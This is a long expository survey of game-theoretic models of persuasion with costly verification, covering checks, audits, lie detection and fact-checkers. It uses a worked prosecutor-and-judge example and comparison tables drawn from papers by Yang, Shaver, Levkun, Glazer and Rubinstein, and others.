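In Yang's example, the extra disclosure does not make up for the missing checks. If nine customers in ten are informed automatically, the error probability is 0.04, because only the uninformed tenth buy the 40 percent of products that are recommended but not worth the price. When customers choose whether to check, the error probability is 0.116, and the platform sells 51.6 percent of its products instead of 44 percent.

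The sender never benefits when checks become cheaper or more reliable. In the example, if the success rate of checks rises from 0.9 to 1 and the fee stays at 0.01, the platform recommends everything above 0.5 and nobody checks. Sales fall to 50 percent, the error probability falls to 0.10, and the customer's payoff rises to 0.075. If the fee divided by the success rate is at least 0.1, the platform can ignore the possibility of checks and recommend everything above 0.2.

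Lukyanov and Safaryan also report, in the published version, that if qualities are spread evenly, cheaper or more reliable checks never make the receiver's final decision less accurate. The result doesn't include what she spends on checks.

### Setting the checking rate before the message

Yang's customer sees the message before she decides whether to check. An insurer that hires a fixed number of adjusters for the year has to decide earlier. *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) studies a receiver in this position. The sender commits to an experiment. The receiver sees which experiment he chose and commits to a probability q of learning the true state. The evidence then arrives, and she checks with probability q whatever it shows. Each increase in q costs more than the last, and checking with certainty has infinite cost.

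Their model has two states and two actions, so it fits the judge's problem. Let Z be the error probability that the prosecutor's evidence would leave her with if she never checked. A check prevents an error with probability Z, so she raises q until the cost of a further small increase equals Z times that increase. If the prosecutor's evidence always incriminates the guilty, he gains from the wrongful convictions that no check prevents:

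sender's gain = (1 − q)Z.

Better evidence lowers Z, which gives him fewer wrongful convictions to begin with, but it also leads the judge to check less. Pramanik and colleagues prove that he discloses at least as much as he would if she couldn't check. He discloses strictly more if, starting from his original evidence, reducing Z by 1 percent would increase the share of unchecked cases by more than 1 percent.

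Suppose a checking rate of q costs the judge 0.2q² per case. (This departs from their assumption about the cost of certainty, but she stays well short of certainty.) She chooses q = Z/0.4, so the prosecutor's gain is Z(1 − Z/0.4), which is highest at Z = 0.2. Out of every hundred defendants, he makes twenty innocent ones look guilty instead of thirty. She checks half of all cases, and his gain is 0.10. Her payoff after checking costs is 0.85, compared with 0.70 if she could not check.

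If the cost were halved to 0.1q², she would still check half of all cases, but the prosecutor would make only ten innocent defendants look guilty, and his gain would halve to 0.05. If the cost were 0.3q² or more, he would keep his original evidence and rely on her to check less often.

Pramanik and colleagues treat the effect on the receiver's welfare as ambiguous, because the evidence improves but she has to pay for her checks. They derive a condition under which she gains. This condition always holds if not checking (q = 0) costs nothing, because the sender's evidence is at least as good as before and the receiver could skip the checks and be no worse off.

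However, she would usually prefer to wait for the evidence. A judge who sets her rate in advance checks half of the exculpatory files, even though these already prove innocence. Once she has an incriminating file, she would like to check it more often than she planned. If she could decide file by file at the same cost, the prosecutor would have to leave her about 77 percent sure of guilt. His gain would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, and her payoff would rise from 0.85 to 0.94.

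The difference is just as clear with a perfect check at a flat fee of 0.2. If the judge must decide in advance whether to check every case or none, she checks none as long as Z is at most 0.2, so the prosecutor can get twenty innocent people convicted in every hundred cases. If she can wait for the file before deciding, he can get only 7.5 convicted. Committing to a checking rate after the prosecutor has chosen his experiment gives her no extra influence over that choice. She would have to commit before he chose, when she could still threaten to check every case unless he improved his evidence.

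### A sender who cannot commit

Now suppose the prosecutor already knows who is guilty and tells the judge whatever he likes. Economists call this cheap talk, because claims cost nothing to make and need not be true. The judge can again pay 0.2 for a perfect check.

The judge can no longer convict anyone on the prosecutor's word alone. If a claim of guilt were enough to convict, he would make it about every defendant, and she would be only 30 percent sure that each one was guilty. So she checks before every conviction, no innocent person goes to prison, and the prosecutor gains nothing. But if he accuses all hundred defendants, she pays for a hundred checks, and her payoff is only 0.80. Her payoff is 0.925 against a prosecutor who can commit, because he makes his evidence reliable enough that she doesn't need to check.

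The sender's commitment can benefit both sides, but it doesn't always. In *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025), the receiver can check one of several aspects of the state. Ball and Gao found in an earlier version that a sender with commitment could extract more from the receiver. Commitment can also be partial, as in Zhou's (2023) model, where a check reveals the plan the sender actually carried out.

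Commitment also changes why the receiver checks. Yang explains that with commitment, the receiver plans to accept the project and checks to catch bad ones. In a cheap-talk model by Zhao (2018), she plans to reject it and checks to find good ones.

In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, Shaver (2025) considers a sender who knows the state, a number between 0 and 1, and claims some value for it. The receiver chooses an action between 0 and 1. She wants the action to match the state, while the sender wants it to be as high as possible. She can check his claim at a cost that only she knows. The check reveals whether he lied, but not the true state. One of Shaver's examples is a politician who makes excuses for a failed policy. A fact-check may show that an excuse is false without showing how much the politician was to blame.

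If communication has any effect, the equilibrium has a threshold equal to the average action a liar can expect. The sender tells the truth when the state is above this threshold, and when it is below, he lies by making one of the claims honest senders make in better states. The receiver checks each of these claims with positive probability.

No claim above the threshold can be made only by honest senders. If one were, the receiver would believe it without checking, and every liar would switch to it. This is why lying persists however low the cost of checking. Shaver considers a case with three equally likely states. As the highest possible checking cost approaches zero, the receiver becomes almost certain to check, but a sender in the lowest state goes on lying. He gains nothing by lying, but if he stopped, the receiver would have no reason to check, and he would be tempted to start again.

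The threshold also depends on how the receiver treats claims she didn't expect anyone to make. Shaver assumes she believes them. In a related model, Sadakane and Tam (2023) assume she attributes them to the worst kind of sender, and some claims then go unchecked in equilibrium.

Shaver distinguishes two effects of checking. The informational effect is that the receiver becomes less uncertain when she learns whether a claim is true. The deterrence effect is that some senders stop lying because she might catch them. For example, suppose the three states are 0, 0.4 and 1, and the checking cost is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, senders in the two lower states both claim 1. A receiver who doesn't check chooses an action of 0.47, and one who catches a lie chooses 0.2. She checks about 14 percent of the time, so a liar can expect an average action of 0.43,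 which is more than the 0.4 that a sender in the middle state could get by telling the truth.

If the highest possible cost fell below about 0.57, the receiver would check more than a quarter of these claims. A liar could then expect less than 0.4, so the sender in the middle state would rather tell the truth. He would avoid lying because a receiver who caught him couldn't tell him apart from a sender in state 0.

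Shaver shows that deterrence can make checks more informative. At some costs there are two equilibria, one in which the sender in the middle state lies and one in which he is honest. If the middle state is a little below 1/2 and costs are near the top of this range, the receiver learns more from checks on average when he is honest. The only sender who still lies is then the one in state 0, and he nearly always claims 1, so a receiver who hears that claim has to distinguish between the two most distant states.

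The receiver is always better off than if she couldn't check, even after paying for her checks. The sender's average payoff doesn't change, because the receiver's action equals the average state given what she knows, so her average action equals the average state however much she checks. Checking shifts payoff from senders in bad states to senders in good ones.

### A fact-checker with its own aims

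In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun 2022), a third-party fact-checker commits first by announcing how often it will check each possible claim. The sender, who knows whether the state is good or bad, then makes a claim or stays silent, and the receiver accepts or rejects. Each check costs the fact-checker something and may fail. The fact-checker may share the receiver's aims, or it may always want her to accept or always want her to reject.

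With the judge's prior of 0.3, the receiver rejects every claim that has not passed a check. An honest sender makes whichever claim the fact-checker checks most often, because he needs a successful check to be accepted. Suppose the fact-checker always checks that claim and one check in ten fails. Out of every 100 claims, 30 are good, and the receiver accepts 27 of those and rejects everything else. More checking helps both the sender and the receiver. If the prior were 0.7, the receiver would accept unless a check exposed a lie, so more checking could hurt the sender but never help him.

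In Levkun's main result, the fact-checker checks as much as it can if the cost of a check is below a threshold, and otherwise doesn't check at all. With 100 senders and a prior of 0.3, at least thirty false claims must accompany the thirty true ones. If there were fewer, the receiver would accept unchecked claims, and every sender in the bad state would lie. The fact-checker therefore pays for at least sixty checks to get 27 true claims accepted. If each acceptance is worth v to the fact-checker, checking is worthwhile when each check costs less than 27v/60, or 0.45v.

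A fact-checker that wants the receiver to reject never checks in this case, because she rejects anyway. A partisan that wants her to accept may check more than an impartial fact-checker, which shares her aims. In Levkun's units, accepting a good claim is worth 1 to this partisan but only 0.5 to the impartial fact-checker, so the partisan checks at costs up to 0.45 and the impartial one only up to 0.225. Levkun acknowledges that this comparison depends on the units. If a correct decision is worth as much to the impartial fact-checker as acceptance is to the partisan, the two thresholds are equal. Whatever the units, a partisan with enough at stake will check at costs where an impartial fact-checker would not.

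A second fact-checker can reduce the amount of checking, because each would rather let the other bear the cost. Suppose a check costs 0.225, and each of the two would check at any cost up to 0.45 if it were alone. In one equilibrium, each successfully checks half of the claims, so together they cover 75 percent, whereas one working alone would cover 90 percent. In other equilibria, only one of them checks. Both check everything only if the cost is below 0.045. Levkun suggests that this may be why fact-checkers seldom check the same claims, citing Lim (2018), who found that the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker and PolitiFact had both checked only one statement in ten.

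The fact-checker's commitment matters most when checks never fail. It can then promise to check every claim that the state is good, so senders in the bad state gain nothing by lying. In the equilibrium that is best for the fact-checker, those senders stay silent, and it keeps checking claims that everyone knows are true. Shaver's receiver could not keep that promise, because she would stop checking once the lies stopped. Even with perfect fact-checking, the sender is accepted in at most 30 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for the prosecutor who could commit to his own investigation and whose judge could not check.

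The models differ in who commits and when, and these differences affect who gains from cheaper checks:

| Model | Who commits | When the decision to check comes | Do checks take place? | Who gains when checks become cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matysková and Montes | Sender | After the evidence | No | The receiver never loses with two states and two actions, under mild conditions; the sender never gains |
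| Lukyanov and Safaryan | Sender | After the evidence | Yes, because the sender doesn't know the receiver's cost | Either side may gain or lose |
| Yang | Sender | After the message | Sometimes, if checks can fail | The sender never gains; the receiver's decisions get no less accurate if qualities are spread evenly |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Sender, then receiver | After the choice of experiment, before the evidence | Yes, at the same rate for all evidence | The receiver gains from being able to check, and the sender loses |
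| Shaver | Nobody | After the claim | Yes | The receiver gains from being able to check; the sender's average payoff stays the same |
| Levkun, receiver rejects by default | Fact-checker | Before the claim | If the cost is below the fact-checker's threshold | Sender and receiver, if the fact-checker starts checking |
| Levkun, receiver accepts by default | Fact-checker | Before the claim | If the cost is below the fact-checker's threshold | The receiver may gain at the sender's expense |

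## What does a fixed budget of checks buy the receiver?

So far the receiver could usually make another check if she was willing to pay for it, but many receivers have a fixed budget of checks. A tax office has only the inspectors it hired at the start of the year, and an employer with one free afternoon can ring only one of a candidate's two former employers. How well the budget protects the receiver depends on what she learns from a check and how much the sender can influence what she checks.

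### Random audits

Suppose the court has enough investigators to audit a share β of cases, which it picks at random. An audit reveals for certain whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor knows β, but not which cases the court will pick.

His file matters only in the cases that the court doesn't audit, so he keeps his original evidence, just as Yang's platform does when most customers read reviews elsewhere. With a prior of 0.3, the judge convicts 30 percent of the defendants whose cases the court audits and 60 percent of the rest, which gives

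sender's gain = (1 − β)π.

Auditing half of all cases therefore halves the prosecutor's gain, from 0.30 to 0.15. By the formula πc/(1 − c), an option to check at a fee of one third of the stake would also limit his gain to 0.15, and the judge would never use it. The error probability is 0.15 either way, but random auditing takes fifty audits per hundred cases to get there. The option gives the prosecutor a reason to improve his evidence. Random audits don't, so they reduce errors only by catching them. To match an unused option at a fee of one tenth of the stake, the court would have to audit eight cases in nine.

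Part of the problem is that the judge wastes some audits, as did the judge who set her checking rate in advance. On average, twenty of the fifty audits fall on files that already prove innocence. Unlike the unused option, though, an audit ensures the right verdict even if the judge is mistaken about the prosecutor's investigation.

### When the receiver sees only a flag

A judge can learn from an audit that a claim is true, that it is false, or that nobody checked it. Some checks have only two possible results. For example, a social media post may be labeled false or left unlabeled, and an unlabeled post may be true or may be false but undetected. Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a check of this kind that flags each false statement with probability q and never flags a true one.

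To fit the prosecutor into their model, suppose he declares each defendant guilty or innocent under a rule he committed to in advance. Under his original rule, he declares thirty innocent people guilty. If q is 0.5, the device flags fifteen of these false accusations. That leaves forty-five unflagged accusations, thirty of them true, so the judge is now 67 percent sure of guilt when she sees one. She needs only 50 percent to convict, so the prosecutor can accuse more innocent people, and he raises the number to sixty of the seventy. The device flags thirty of them, leaving thirty unflagged, and the judge is back at even odds. She convicts sixty defendants, the same number as without the device.

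If the device catches each lie with probability q, the prosecutor lies about an innocent defendant with probability (3/7)/(1 − q), as long as this is at most 1. This probability rises from 0.43 with no detection to 0.86 when the device catches half of all lies. He still accuses 3/7 of innocent defendants without being flagged, so the conviction rate stays at 0.6 and the judge's payoff at 0.70.

The prosecutor can't respond to random audits by lying more, because an unaudited file is exactly as credible as it was before. The court was as likely to pick a true accusation as a false one, so the judge learns nothing when it doesn't pick this one. With flags, a file without a flag becomes more credible to the judge, and the prosecutor uses up that extra credibility by lying more.

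When the device catches 4/7 of lies, or about 0.57, the prosecutor accuses all hundred defendants. The judge gains only when the device catches more than that. The prosecutor then starts to declare some guilty defendants innocent. If the device flags such a statement, it proves the defendant guilty, and the judge convicts. If it doesn't, enough of the remaining defendants he has declared innocent are guilty to keep her at even odds, and she convicts anyway. With a prior of 0.3 and a standard of proof of 1/2, the formulas give a gain of (1 − q)/(2 − q) in this range.

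| Share of cases audited, or chance that a lie is flagged | Sender's gain with audits | Sender's gain with flags | Innocent defendants accused, with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 97% |

In a later version of *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) treat random audits as a variant called state detection, and confirm that the sender's problem then reduces to the standard one. They also find that flags can do even less than the table suggests. If the prosecutor may make vague statements, he can call a defendant "either guilty or innocent", which is always true and so is never flagged. He says this about all thirty guilty defendants and thirty of the innocent ones, declares the rest innocent, and gets sixty convictions without lying. With three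 or more states, flags don't affect either player's payoff even when he has to be precise. An audit would still work in both cases, because it reveals the state whatever he says.

False alarms slightly hurt the sender without helping the receiver. If the device catches fewer than 57 percent of lies and also flags a small share r of true statements, the prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 0.6 to 0.6(1 − r). The judge's payoff does not change, because she now acquits a few guilty people whom the device wrongly flagged.

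Min and Ederer suggest that their result may explain why some politicians lie more as fact-checkers watch them more closely, and mention that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his first presidency. That is weak evidence, since much else changed in those years. The model also assumes that the sender doesn't mind being caught and can commit to a rate of lying. Changing either assumption would tend to make closer checking reduce lying. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in a 2018 model without commitment that Min and Ederer discuss, found that better detection reduces lying.

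### One check for a claim with several parts

A budget can also be too small to verify even a single claim. Suppose an employer wants to hire a worker only if his record was good in both of his previous two jobs, but has time to interview only one former employer. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what rule such a listener should follow. The speaker knows every part of the state, and his claims are cheap talk. The listener picks the rule with the lowest probability of error and announces how she will respond to each thing he might say, including which part she will check.

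In one of their examples, the claim has three parts, each independently good or bad with equal probability. The listener should accept if at least two are good. If she can't check at all, she learns nothing from the speaker and errs half the time.

Suppose she asks him to show her that the first part or the second part is good, and accepts if he can. Every speaker with two good parts passes this test. Two speakers who should fail also pass: the one with only the first part good and the one with only the second. Since all eight combinations are equally likely, she errs with probability 2/8. No rule that fixes the check in advance does better. She could do equally well without listening, by checking the first part and accepting if it is good.

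Now suppose she asks him to name two good parts, tosses a coin to decide which one to check, and accepts if that part is good. A speaker with at least two good parts always passes. A speaker with only one must also name a bad part, so she catches him half the time. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one good part, so the error probability is 3 × 1/2 × 1/8, or 3/16.

Flipping a coin to decide which part to check helps the receiver because a speaker who knows which part she will check needs only that part to be good. If he doesn't know, she might check any part he names, so one check gives her some of the benefit of two.

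Glazer and Rubinstein use an argument they call the L-principle to prove that the listener can't get her probability of error below 3/16. A speaker whose first two parts are good and whose third is bad should be accepted. Two speakers who should be rejected each differ from him in one part, as one lacks the first good part and the other lacks the second. A single check can distinguish him from at most one of them. So whatever the listener does after hearing his claim, either she wrongly rejects him or at least one of the other two could make the same claim and be accepted. The three error probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1.

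The example contains three such trios, one for each pair of good parts. In the sum of the three inequalities, each speaker with exactly two good parts appears once and each speaker with one good part appears twice. Erring half the time on each of the three speakers with one good part therefore satisfies the summed inequality with the fewest errors, and the coin does this.

The gain from randomizing is larger when a single part tells her nothing. In another example, a defense lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one of them. If each witness is equally likely to give any of ten accounts, the judge errs in 9 percent of cases under the best fixed rule. She errs in 5 percent if she asks the lawyer for both accounts and tosses a coin to decide which witness to question. A lawyer whose witnesses agree must misreport one account, and he doesn't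 know which one she will test.

But randomizing can also do harm. Suppose a worker's performance in each of two jobs is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire him if the two add up to at least 1. If she asks for both numbers and checks one at random, every unqualified worker can report one truthfully, inflate the other and be hired half the time. She then errs a quarter of the time, no better than if she had ignored his reports. Her best rule is to hire anyone who can show a score of at least 2/3 in either job, which cuts her errors to one in six. Most workers with a score that high are qualified, so she has less need to guard against the few who aren't. Glazer and Rubinstein show that she doesn't need to randomize when there are two evenly spread scores, provided that a higher score always favors acceptance and that mixing two unqualified records never produces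 a qualified one.

With two parts, the listener never needs to randomize with anything more complicated than a fair coin, and she can always keep her error probability at or below 1/3. If good claims make up a share δ of all claims, she errs with probability δ by rejecting everything, and with probability at most (1 − δ)/2 by checking a random part. The smaller of these two bounds is largest when δ is 1/3, where both equal 1/3. With the judge's prior of 0.3, this guarantee is no better than acquitting everyone.

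The receiver doesn't have to commit to the best rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, for two-part claims, she will want to follow the rule when the time comes if the speaker responds to it suitably. In the three-part example, the two parts the speaker names are equally likely to be false, so she is willing to toss a coin to choose which one to check.

This leaves open which rule the two of them would settle on if she announced none. In *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, Gao (2019) reports an early version of Ball and Gao's model, with a buyer who can check one attribute of a product and makes no promises. The seller points to the k best attributes, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good. The seller prefers a small k, because a product with one good attribute then always passes. But passing is then weaker evidence that the product is good, so a small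 k works only if the price is low.

The three-part claim shows what goes wrong otherwise. If the speaker named only his best part and the listener checked it, she would accept everyone with at least one good part and err with probability 3/8. She could halve that probability by checking a part he didn't name, so she would ignore his advice, and he would have no reason to give it honestly. If he names his two best parts, her best choice is to check one of them.

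Gao adds that a seller without commitment can benefit from the buyer's check if she would otherwise have bought nothing, because seeing a good attribute for herself may persuade her to buy. If she would have bought anyway, the check can only reduce his sales.

### When one check reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found cases in which a receiver who can check only one part of the sender's information learns all of it. In their leading example, a firm wants to know a job candidate's skill at mathematics, x, and at coding, y. The candidate knows both and wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible, perhaps because it will set his salary. The firm has time to test only one of the two skills.

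The firm can learn both of the applicant's skills, x in mathematics and y in coding, by giving him only one test. It asks him to choose the probability p of getting the mathematics test, and tells him that it expects him to choose x/(x + y). Suppose his skills are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.3 in coding, so he should choose 2/3. If he gets the mathematics test and scores 0.6, the firm infers from his choice of p that his coding skill is half as high, or 0.3. If he gets the coding test and scores 0.3, it infers that his mathematics skill is twice as high, or 0.6.

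Could he do better by choosing another p? After a mathematics test, the firm estimates his total as x/p, and after a coding test as y/(1 − p). He gets the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so on average its estimate is

p × x/p + (1 − p) × y/(1 − p) = x + y,

whatever p he names. If he says 1/2, for instance, the firm puts his total at 1.2 after a mathematics test and at 0.6 after a coding test, which averages to the true 0.9. He can't gain by lying. The firm doesn't need to know how skills are distributed among candidates, and it doesn't have to commit to the lottery, since it expects to learn the same thing from either test.

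Glazer and Rubinstein's employer also faces two numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, cares about their sum and has one check, yet she can't avoid an error in one case out of six. The results differ because the senders want different things. Carroll and Egorov's candidate gets a salary that rises in step with the firm's estimate, so an overestimate after one test and an underestimate after the other cancel out. If the firm instead hired everyone with an estimated total of at least 1, the candidate with 0.6 and 0.3 would certainly be rejected for telling the truth, but choosing 1/2 would get him hired half the time.

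Risk aversion does not undermine full revelation, because it makes a candidate like such gambles even less. Carroll and Egorov show that any rule that reveals everything still does so if the sender's payoff is replaced by a concave function of it. This result does not extend to accept-or-reject decisions, because they turn the payoff into a step function, which is not concave.

They also work out exactly which payoffs allow full learning. With two parts, let V(x, y) be what the sender gets if the receiver believes that his skills are x and y, and set V(0, 0) to zero. Consider a candidate with no mathematical skill who pretends to have x. If the firm believes the worst of anyone it catches lying, he gets nothing when it tests mathematics and V(x, y) when it tests coding. By telling the truth he gets V(0, y). To deter him, the firm must test mathematics with probability at least 1 − V(0, y)/V(x,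 y). By the same reasoning, it must test coding with probability at least 1 − V(x, 0)/V(x, y). The two probabilities have to fit into a single test, so their sum can't exceed 1, which requires

V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

The condition holds when the skills are substitutes, meaning that one adds less to the candidate's payoff if he already has the other. If only his better skill counts, for example, the firm tests the one he reports as higher. The condition fails when the skills are complements. If the payoff depends on his weaker skill, a candidate with only one skill gets nothing by being honest, so the firm would have to test both with certainty.

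Acceptance often depends on a combination of good results. If an employer will hire a worker only when both jobs went well, one good job alone gains the worker nothing. The same is true of one good part for a speaker who needs two out of three. In these cases one check can't reveal everything, so the receiver has to accept some errors or find the resources for more checks.

### A budget as a price per check

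To the receiver, one more check is worth the reduction in expected loss it would bring. Economists call this value the shadow price of her budget.

Suppose the judge receives a hundred files. Twenty leave her at even odds, twenty leave her 80 percent sure of guilt, and sixty leave her 93 percent sure of innocence. She can have thirty checked, and she chooses them after seeing the whole pile. A check is worth the chance that she would otherwise reach a wrong verdict, which is 0.5 for the even-odds files, 0.2 for the 80 percent files and 0.07 for the 93 percent files. She does best to check all twenty even-odds files and ten of the 80 percent files. One more check would be worth 0.2 to her, so 0.2 is the shadow price of a check. A judge who could buy unlimited checks at 0.2 each would also check the even-odds files and skip the 93 percent files, but she would be indifferent about checking the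 80 percent files.

The shadow price can differ a great deal from one kind of check to another:

- Under random audits it is 0.3 at every audit rate, because each extra audit picks a case blindly and prevents an error with probability 0.3.
- If the judge can aim her checks at incriminating files and the prosecutor keeps his original evidence, it is 0.5 until she has checked all sixty.
- For lie flags it is zero until the device catches 57 percent of lies. Min and Ederer conclude that a receiver should never pay for better detection unless it takes her past that point. From there each further point is worth more than the last, so a judge who could buy detection at a constant price per point should buy either all of it or none.
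- For the claim with three parts, the first check reduces the error probability by 5/16, the second by 3/16 and the third by nothing.

The comparison with a price works less well when checks are useful only together. Take the worker who deserves the job only if both of his previous jobs went well, and suppose that each went well with probability 1/2. With no checks, the employer rejects everyone and errs a quarter of the time. One check doesn't improve on this under any rule. By the L-principle, her error probabilities for the qualified worker and for the two workers with one good job add up to at least 1, and each of these three makes up a quarter of all applicants. With two checks she never errs. The first check is thus worth nothing by itself, but the pair is worth 0.25. An employer who weighed one check at a time against its price would never start, even if she could have both for 0.1.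 (If each job went well with probability 0.8, one check would already cut her errors from 36 to 16 percent.)

A more serious difference is that the sender can influence the shadow price. If checks have a fixed price, the judge can decide about each file separately, because checking one doesn't raise the price of checking the next. Under a budget, each check she uses on one file leaves one fewer for the others.

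Suppose the judge can have sixty files in a hundred checked, again after seeing them all. The prosecutor's original evidence produces exactly sixty incriminating files. She checks every one, so he gains nothing, and a sixty-first check would not help her. But he can change the evidence to produce sixty weak files, covering 18 guilty and 42 innocent defendants, which leave her 30 percent sure of guilt. He also produces about 17 strong files, covering 12 guilty and 5 innocent defendants, which leave her 70 percent sure. He clears the other 23 innocent people.

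A check is now worth 0.3 on either a weak or a strong file, because without it the judge would wrongly acquit on three in ten weak files and wrongly convict on three in ten strong ones. If the prosecutor makes the strong files very slightly stronger, she uses all sixty checks on the weak ones and convicts everyone with a strong file without checking, including about five innocent people. His gain rises from zero to 0.05. He loses no convictions among the guilty defendants with weak files, since the checks identify all 18 of them.

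This would not work on a judge who paid a fixed fee for each check. If the fee was below 0.3, she would check the strong files as well as the weak ones. It also doesn't work on a judge with a small budget. Up to forty checks per hundred cases, the prosecutor does best with his original evidence, and he loses an average of one wrongful conviction for every two checks. He gains by giving her more to check only when she has enough checks to cover most of the incriminating files.

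She could stop him by committing to check first the files on which she would otherwise convict. He would then have at most sixty such files to offer, and she could check them all. But the promise is hard to keep, because once she has the padded pile, checking a weak file is worth slightly more to her than checking a strong one.

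## When does cheaper checking leave the receiver worse off?

If the sender's evidence stayed the same, cheaper checks could only help the receiver, because she could check exactly as before and pay less. Cheaper checks can therefore hurt her only if the sender changes his evidence. The judge benefited when her prosecutor changed his, because cheaper checks forced him to tell her more. But a sender may instead tell the receiver less if she has more than two actions to choose from, if her only check is a test of fixed accuracy, or if his evidence costs him money.

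### An investor and her cautious adviser

Suppose an investor thinks the market is equally likely to rise or fall. She can sell a lot, sell a little, do nothing, buy a little or buy a lot. Her adviser can find out which way the market will go. Both want her to trade in the right direction, but if she knew the direction she would make a large trade, and he would prefer a small one. Since he can't forbid large trades, he can prevent one only by keeping her from being sure enough to make it.

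Matysková and Montes analyze this conflict in an abstract form. The state ω is −1 or 1, and the receiver's action a is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Her loss is (2ω − a)² and the sender's is (ω − a)², so she wants her action to be −2 or 2, depending on the state, while he wants it to be −1 or 1. She can learn more about the state at a Shannon cost with price λ.

A receiver who can't learn picks the action closest to her average target. She does nothing if her probability μ that the state is 1 lies between 0.375 and 0.625. She moves by 1 if μ is between 0.625 and 0.875, and by 2 if it is higher. Below 0.375 she does the same in the opposite direction. The sender loses 1 if he reveals everything, because she overshoots his target by 1, and also loses 1 if he reveals nothing, because she does nothing. His best evidence leaves μ at either 0.125 or 0.875, where she is as sure as she can be without moving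 by 2. She then moves by 1, in the right direction seven times out of eight. His average loss is 0.5 and hers is 2.

Now suppose she can learn. At 0.875 she can't decide between 1 and 2, so a little more information would be useful to her. If the adviser kept his evidence the same, she would investigate and sometimes make the large move he wants to prevent. Making her surer would stop her from investigating, but only because she would make the large move at once. He therefore makes her less sure, until 1 is clearly her best action. The cheaper her learning, the further he has to stay from 0.875. In Matysková and Montes's solution, the probability that she moves in the wrong direction is

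e^(7/λ)(e^(1/λ) − 1)/(e^(8/λ) − 1),

which is 1/8 when learning is impossibly expensive and increases as λ falls.

| Price of learning, λ | Posteriors the sender produces | Chance of moving in the wrong direction | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cannot learn | 0.125 and 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.156 and 0.844 | 0.156 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.195 and 0.805 | 0.195 | 2.56 | 0.78 |
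| 6 | 0.208 and 0.792 | 0.208 | 2.67 | 0.83 |
| Below 5.997 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The receiver doesn't investigate in any of these cases, so her extra losses come entirely from worse evidence. Both players do worse as λ falls to 6. The receiver would be better off if she could promise never to investigate, but the adviser would have no reason to believe her.

When the price of learning falls just below 6, her loss drops from 2.67 to zero. Learning is so cheap that whenever she investigates, she learns enough to make a large move, and no evidence will persuade her to make a small one. Since the adviser can't prevent large moves, he tells her everything so that they are at least in the right direction. A moderate fall in the price of learning therefore hurts her, but a large one helps her a great deal.

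The harm depends on whether the sender or the receiver is more cautious. If the targets are reversed, so that she wants to move by 1 and he wants her to move by 2, he reveals everything at every λ. She won't make a large move even with full information, so he gains nothing by withholding any.

The harm also depends on the receiver having more than two actions. The prosecutor can always make the judge surer of guilt without losing the conviction, because convicting remains her best action up to certainty. The adviser can't do the same with the investor, because he wants her to make a small purchase. She does nothing if her confidence is too low and buys a lot if it is too high. Matysková and Montes report that three actions and two states are enough to construct examples of harm, even when the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. They don't have a general condition for when harm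 occurs.

### A test she can buy only once

Even a judge choosing between two verdicts can be worse off when checking gets cheaper, if she can run only one imperfect test. In *Testing, disclosure and approval*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a receiver who sees the sender's evidence and can then pay a fixed fee for a test with two possible results and a fixed accuracy. They find that the receiver may prefer to commit to a worse test. Matysková and Montes attribute this to the test's rigidity, which the sender exploits, and solve a very similar example.

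In the judge's version of that example, the test costs c and is right 80 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. If she follows the result, her payoff is 0.8 − c whatever she believed beforehand. She therefore convicts without a test if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.8 − c, acquits without one if it is below 0.2 + c, and tests in between.

The prosecutor can deter the test in the usual way, with posteriors of 0 and 0.8 − c. But because the test incriminates one innocent defendant in five, he can also leave the judge just suspicious enough to order it and rely on false positives. With a prior of 0.3, he prefers to deter the test if the fee is above about 0.064 and to exploit it if the fee is lower.

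| Fee for the test | Posteriors the prosecutor produces | Share of cases tested | Probability of conviction | Error probability | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test available | 0 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.07 | 0 and 0.73 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.06 | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

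When the fee falls from 0.07 to 0.06, the error probability almost doubles and the judge's payoff drops from 0.89 to 0.74, which is what she would get without a prosecutor by ordering a test in every case. The prosecutor's files proved 59 of every 100 defendants innocent at the higher fee, but they prove none innocent at the lower one. He now produces 92 weak files, each of which leaves her 26 percent sure of guilt, and 8 strong ones. The test incriminates about 14 of the 68 innocent defendants with weak files and clears about 5 of the 24 guilty ones.

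A judge who could keep learning would avoid this problem. When a weak file tests positive, she is still only 58 percent sure of guilt and would pay 0.06 for a second, independent test. The prosecutor benefits because the judge can't buy one. This test also differs from the investigator who sometimes fails to find the truth, because it can be wrong without the judge knowing.

A more accurate test can hurt her too. At a fee of 0.06, a test that is right 75 percent of the time gives her a payoff of 0.865, because the prosecutor prefers to deter her from using it. Raising its accuracy to 80 percent reduces her payoff to 0.74. Making the 80 percent test free recovers only part of this loss. A free test would have to be right 89 percent of the time to leave her as well off as she was when she could buy the 80 percent test for 0.07.

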